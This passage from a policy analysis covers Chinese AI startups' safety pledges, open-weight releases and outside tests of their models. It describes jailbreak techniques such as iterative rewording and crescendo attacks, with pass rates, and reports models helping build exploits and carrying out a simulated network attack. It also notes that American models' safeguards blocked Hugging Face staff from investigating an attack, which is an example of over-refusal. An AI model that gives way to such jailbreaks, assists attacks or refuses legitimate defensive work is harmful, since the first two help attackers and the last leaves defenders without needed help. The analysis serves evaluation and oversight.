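This makes indifference a less convincing explanation for the missing framework. But the ban would apply to every company at once and to systems nobody had built, whereas a framework would have limited Zhipu's own next model.

### CAICT's tests of open models

CAICT also ran its own tests, which addressed a frontier risk much more directly than the compulsory registration exam does. In July 2025 it assessed 15 open-source models that write code. Nine were Alibaba's Qwen models, four were Zhipu's GLM models and two came from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). All three developers had signed the AIIA commitments.

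The tests covered malfunctions, such as faulty or invented code, and misuse, such as writing malware. The three kinds of task were turning a written request into code, rewriting existing code, and describing code in words. CAICT describes a test set of more than 15,000 items for coding models, covering nine programming languages and 13 methods of attack. The testers built it by turning fragments of real open-source projects into risky examples and phrasing the malicious requests in ways meant to get past a model's refusals. The July tests probably used this set or an earlier version of it.

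CAICT rated one model's risk "controllable", three low, nine medium and two high. It released the full figures in November 2025, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports them in detail. In tests of turning requests into code, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm unchanged. The models refused less than 40% of the more advanced prompt attacks and resisted malicious requests to rewrite code in 53.7% of cases.

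Those numbers are poor for companies that had promised to red-team each model before release. But some of the models may have predated the pledge, and working attack code is far from enough for a successful attack on a defended network.

CAICT anonymised most of the results, so they show very little about Zhipu. Zhipu supplied four of the 15 models. These could be the four rated below medium risk, or they could include both of the high-risk models. Naming the models would have let customers compare them and given each company a reason to improve.

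### A preview of regulation, or mostly talk

The AIIA commitments may matter more than their wording suggests. Singer noted that in 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups under CAICT officials wrote recommendations and a joint self-discipline pledge for industry, which the government later used as the basis for its rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the pattern holds, the government will also base regulation on the 2024 commitments. Singer also thought the domestic pledge might lead more Chinese companies to sign the Seoul commitments, and MiniMax and 01.AI did so ten days after the article appeared.

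Concordia AI reports that in March 2025 the ministry's new standards committee published a draft plan to complete standards on subjects such as risk classification and AI agent safety in two to three years. CAICT also invited companies to register for a 2026 round of tests, after which it would issue certificates and publish the results.

Nine months after making that case, Singer co-wrote the more sceptical article about the "second round". Elmgren and colleagues argued that Chinese policy put development and economic growth ahead of frontier safety. They noted that the association behind the revised commitments had no dedicated staff or budget, and they proposed judging Chinese companies by whether they kept their promises. CAICT's priorities are consistent with their argument about policy. According to Concordia AI, CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in its November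 2025 safety report because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term, though very severe.

Conduct so far supports the sceptics, since the Seoul deadline passed and no framework appeared. That doesn't refute the argument about regulation, because companies can neglect a pledge for years before a ministry turns it into a rule. But the precedent suggests that the rule would resemble the pledge. A law modelled on the AIIA commitments would usefully require Zhipu to appoint a head of safety, red-team its models and protect its data, but it wouldn't require Zhipu to say which model it would refuse to release.

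Only the Seoul commitments ask for that, and the pressure to honour them has probably weakened. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had all published frameworks, had since diluted or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a red line.

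## How DeepSeek changed the companies' strategies and model releases

On 20 January 2025, three weeks before the Seoul deadline, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. It was strong, cheap to run and free to download, under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and redistribute it. The release gave the tigers a more urgent concern than safety frameworks. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that DeepSeek had attached tighter commercial terms to its previous model, V3, less than a month earlier.

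Before R1, a startup could charge for a model that customers couldn't get elsewhere. Customers could download R1 for free or rent it from any cloud company that hosted it. Those hosts hadn't paid for pretraining, so they could charge little more than the cost of computing. A startup that had spent 300 million yuan on a training run had no obvious way to earn it back, and its investors had to question whether to fund another. A slightly better model than R1 wouldn't have helped much. Meinhardt and colleagues argue that users liked DeepSeek's models because they were free, adaptable and good enough for many purposes, even where other models performed better.

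Moonshot had the worst timing, releasing Kimi K1.5, a stopgap while it finished the larger Kimi K2, on the same day as R1. The launch made little impression, according to KrASIA's *China's “AI tigers” return to the ring*. Monthly users of its Kimi chatbot fell from 36 million in November 2024 to 9.67 million by September 2025, according to the AI-generated digest of Caixin Global's *China's AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025). DeepSeek was probably not the only cause, since ByteDance's Doubao was also growing quickly and had 172 million users by December. Morale suffered across the six companies, and by early July around 41% of their staff had marked themselves as open to new jobs on Maimai, a recruitment site.

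### Two companies withdrew and four kept training

01.AI and Baichuan had begun to withdraw before DeepSeek released R1, so R1 does not fully explain the split that followed among the six startups. Caixin Global dates 01.AI's decision to stop training its own foundation models to mid-2024, and Baichuan's first cutbacks to the end of that year. The cost of pretraining and the price war of May 2024 better explain why the two companies began to retreat, though R1 made the retreat much harder to reverse.

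01.AI moved into software for particular industries, such as gaming and legal services, and later built its products on DeepSeek's models, so those products started from whatever safety training DeepSeek had done. Baichuan turned to medicine. Its co-founder Hong Tao left in December 2024, citing personal reasons, and another co-founder, Xie Jian, was leaving in July 2025. AI Proem's *“Four Tigers” Fate Divides, Big Tech Rejoices, Manus Moves to Singapore* (2025) suggested that this might be the beginning of the end for Baichuan as a serious developer of language models. A company that stops building general-purpose models is less likely to create the AGI that Wang Xiaochuan had compared to nuclear bombs, but the accounts of Baichuan's retreat give commercial reasons.

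Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun kept training models. Moonshot put 80% of its effort into foundational research. StepFun supplied models to phone makers such as Honor and OPPO, and raised money in a round led by a Shanghai state investment company.

Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan on revenue of 191 million yuan in the first half of 2025, and MiniMax lost roughly 3.6 billion yuan in the first three quarters. Both turned to the stock market. Zhipu began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and raised HK$4.35 billion ($555.5 million), and MiniMax followed a day later, raising HK$4.82 billion ($615.5 million), as Lin reports. At the rate of its losses in the first half of 2025, Zhipu's proceeds would have lasted less than ten months, though a net loss can include non-cash charges. The losses did not seem to deter investors, and by 20 April Zhipu's shares had risen to more than eight times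 their listing price and MiniMax's to more than five times.

### What the companies gave away

| Company | Main open releases before R1 | Main open releases after R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI | ChatGLM-6B (March 2023), GLM-4 (June 2024), CodeGeeX4 (July 2024), GLM-Edge (November 2024) | GLM-4.5 (July 2025), GLM-4.6 (September 2025), GLM-5.2 (June 2026), GLM-5.3 (August 2026) |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-Text-01 (January 2025) | MiniMax-M1 (June 2025), M2 (October 2025) |
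| Moonshot AI | None of its main models | Moonlight (February 2025), Kimi K2 (July 2025), Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
| StepFun | None of its main models | Step-3 (July 2025) |
| Baichuan | Baichuan-7B (mid-2023) | No part in the mid-2025 wave of launches |
| 01.AI | Yi models (from November 2023) | No part in the mid-2025 wave of launches |

Half of the group had published weights long before R1, so the bigger change was in what they released. Baichuan-7B had 7 billion parameters, while Kimi K2 has about a trillion and was Moonshot's best model when it came out. KrASIA describes open weights and detailed technical papers as standard practice since DeepSeek's breakthrough.

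MiniMax fits this account less well. It published MiniMax-Text-01, described in *MiniMax-01* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2025), a few days before R1 came out, so R1 can't have prompted that decision. V3, which came out in late December, might have encouraged it.

Yang Zhilin of Moonshot said in February 2024 that a company that was behind might open its models. Moonshot was behind after DeepSeek released R1, so the open release of Kimi K2 was consistent with his earlier view.

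The companies said they released their models mostly to advance research. Zhipu wrote in *GLM-4.5* (2025) that it was releasing the model to advance work on reasoning and agents, and MiniMax wrote in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) that it wanted to "facilitate collaboration and advancement in the field". The commercial argument was that releases attracted attention. An app developer at the Shanghai conference in July 2025 told KrASIA that a model's first users are always developers, and that a company could reach them just by posting a link. Meinhardt and colleagues write that the labs also hoped to gain credibility abroad and steer some of those users towards paid services.

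A shortage of chips also made openness more attractive. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese startups struggle to serve their users and train the next model at the same time. If they publish the weights, other companies can serve some of those users. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions in July 2026, three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Moonshot still planned to publish the weights that month.

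None of these reasons concerns safety. The nearest thing to a safety argument is Yang's older worry that a few people might control AGI.

### What published weights do to safeguards

A company that runs its own model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, screen questions and answers with a separate filter, watch for suspicious accounts and ban them, and fix weaknesses as people find them. Publishing the weights removes all of these protections except the trained refusals, which users can train away. Later fixes don't reach the copies people already have.

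Closed models also have weaknesses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in models from xAI and Google. These are prompts that get past a model's refusals on almost any subject. But xAI and Google can patch these jailbreaks. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes releasing models in tiers, with open weights only where there is credible evidence that developers can contain the risks.

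China's registration exam does little to prevent misuse of published weights, because it doesn't apply to someone who runs Kimi K2 on a server in another country. Before publishing weights, a developer therefore needs to know what the model could help a malicious user do once its refusals are removed.

### The tests in the release papers

None of the three main papers from mid-2025 answers that question, though they differ a lot in how much they test.

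MiniMax's paper on M1 reports tests of mathematics, coding, factual accuracy and several other skills, but no safety tests. MiniMax may have run safety tests privately. It had promised six months earlier, in the AIIA commitments, to red-team its models before release and to disclose its safety measures.

Zhipu tested GLM-4.5 on SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English on subjects such as ethics, mental health, privacy and illegal activities. GLM-4.5 scored 89.9%, close to Kimi K2 (90.5%) and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (89.7%). It did worst on unfairness and bias, at 77.4%. SafetyBench is a weak test of frontier risks because it measures whether a model can recognize the acceptable answer, and a model with a perfect score could still write malware on request.

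Moonshot went further, using a program called Promptfoo to generate hostile prompts for its *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) and having human reviewers check the responses. The prompts covered subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cybercrime and malicious code. Some were plain requests, while others used an iterative jailbreak, which rewords a request until one version works, or a "crescendo", which builds up to the request over a conversation. The table gives the percentage of tests that Kimi K2 passed.

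| Subject | Plain request | Iterative jailbreak | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 98.0 | 92.2 | 64.7 |
| Crime, including weapons | 100 | 57.6 | 56.1 |
| Misinformation | 97.3 | 64.0 | 85.7 |
| Privacy | 100 | 76.7 | 96.7 |
| Security, including malicious code | 77.8 | 43.9 | 68.3 |

Kimi K2 refused every plain request about crime but passed less than 60% of the iterative jailbreak tests, in which the attacker persists. Among the other open models, DeepSeek-V3 passed only 21.2% of these tests on crime and Alibaba's Qwen3 passed 53.0%.

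The sample was also tiny, with at most six prompts for each combination of subject and method. The crime category has 11 subjects, so it had at most 66 prompts per method. About six iterative jailbreaks concerned chemical and biological weapons, but Moonshot reported only the average for the whole category. Moonshot also published a base version of Kimi K2, the pretrained model before it was trained to follow instructions and refuse requests, but the red-teaming covered only the finished version.

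Moonshot published its report two and a half weeks after releasing the weights, and Zhipu published its own a week and a half after releasing its weights, so nobody outside the companies could have used these test results to argue against release.

Moonshot did the most safety testing despite having signed neither safety pledge, and MiniMax, which had signed both, reported no safety tests. DeepSeek later disclosed more about safety than any of the six startups, in a 12-page report included in the peer-reviewed paper on R1.

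### What outside testers found in 2026

By the summer of 2026, the models were strong enough for governments to test whether they could help with cyberattacks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released on 16 June. Its overall ability was similar to that of an OpenAI model from six months earlier, and its skill at cyberattacks matched that of an Anthropic model from four months earlier.

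CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, and that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, though it seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models. The Next Web reports that in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it.

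The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI then tested Moonshot's next flagship together before its weights were due out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main experiments:

- On ExploitBench, 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running any code it liked on the target. The best American models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average, with their safeguards switched off.
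- In a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 step 11, against 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. An expert would need about 20 hours.

The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate route in, so success there doesn't mean that Kimi K3 could break into a well-run bank. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack, and the testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended companies on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

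Concordia AI tracks the wider field through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety on loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The stagnation is less surprising given that none of the three 2025 release papers included a test of whether a model would deceive its developers or resist correction.

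### The GLM-5.3 delay

On 14 August 2026 Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks, citing the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws. During the delay, it gave selected security partners access and tested and strengthened the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified a delay this way before (eWeek, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, 2026).

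Zhipu had helped create the problem. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says the model's ability to build exploits grew more than Zhipu had intended. In Zhipu's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 24.4% for GLM-5.2. The GLM-5.2 score matches the governments' result, which is some reason to trust the GLM-5.3 score.

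The weights came out on 25 August, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. By 2 September people had downloaded them more than 94,000 times. The licence requires some cloud businesses to pass a Zhipu security review before commercial use, only if they and their affiliates take in more than $10 billion a year. This requirement might give Zhipu some influence over the largest hosts, but it won't stop ransomware gangs from using the model.

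An 11-day delay can still do some good, because attackers can't use flaws that maintainers fix before a release. Zhipu said its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, but it acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, still require organizations to register for their most capable hacking models.

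It is also unclear what test result would have led Zhipu to withhold the weights permanently, which a safety framework would have specified in advance. Zhipu had commercial reasons not to wait long. The Bloomberg analyst Robert Lea described its finances at the time as completely unsustainable.

Moonshot later curbed offensive cyber uses of Kimi, Concordia AI reported in October 2026. These limits may work well on Moonshot's own service, but they can't affect copies of Kimi K3 that other people had already downloaded.

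### Whether the benefits justify the risk

The best evidence for openness comes from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. After OpenAI's test agents broke into the site, its staff tried to use American models to investigate the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The staff used GLM-5.2 instead, which was useful because it would process attack code, a behavior SaferAI counted against it.

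After the GLM-5.3 launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with this level of skill would speed up attacks. He has an interest in saying so because he runs a competitor with closed models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that such alarm may be exaggerated, because Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code in the governments' tests. That is fair for Kimi K3, but GLM-5.3 scored far higher on the same benchmark a few weeks later.

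Webster offers a better reason for calm. An attacker needs expertise, motivation and a lot of computing power as well as a model, and it isn't obvious how many groups lack only the model. This argument gets weaker as models do more of the expert's work, and Kimi K3 had already completed one entire simulated attack by itself.

Most open models seem to benefit researchers and small companies. Those benefits are a weaker argument for publishing a model trained to find security flaws, because vetted access would give defenders much of the same help, provided they had registered before an emergency. Zhipu had already set up a vetted-access programme for GLM-5.3 and could have relied on it for longer before publishing the weights.

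Zhipu may not be free to make that choice alone for much longer. In July 2026, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Zhipu, Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models (CNAS, 2026). In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect a system in which companies release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.
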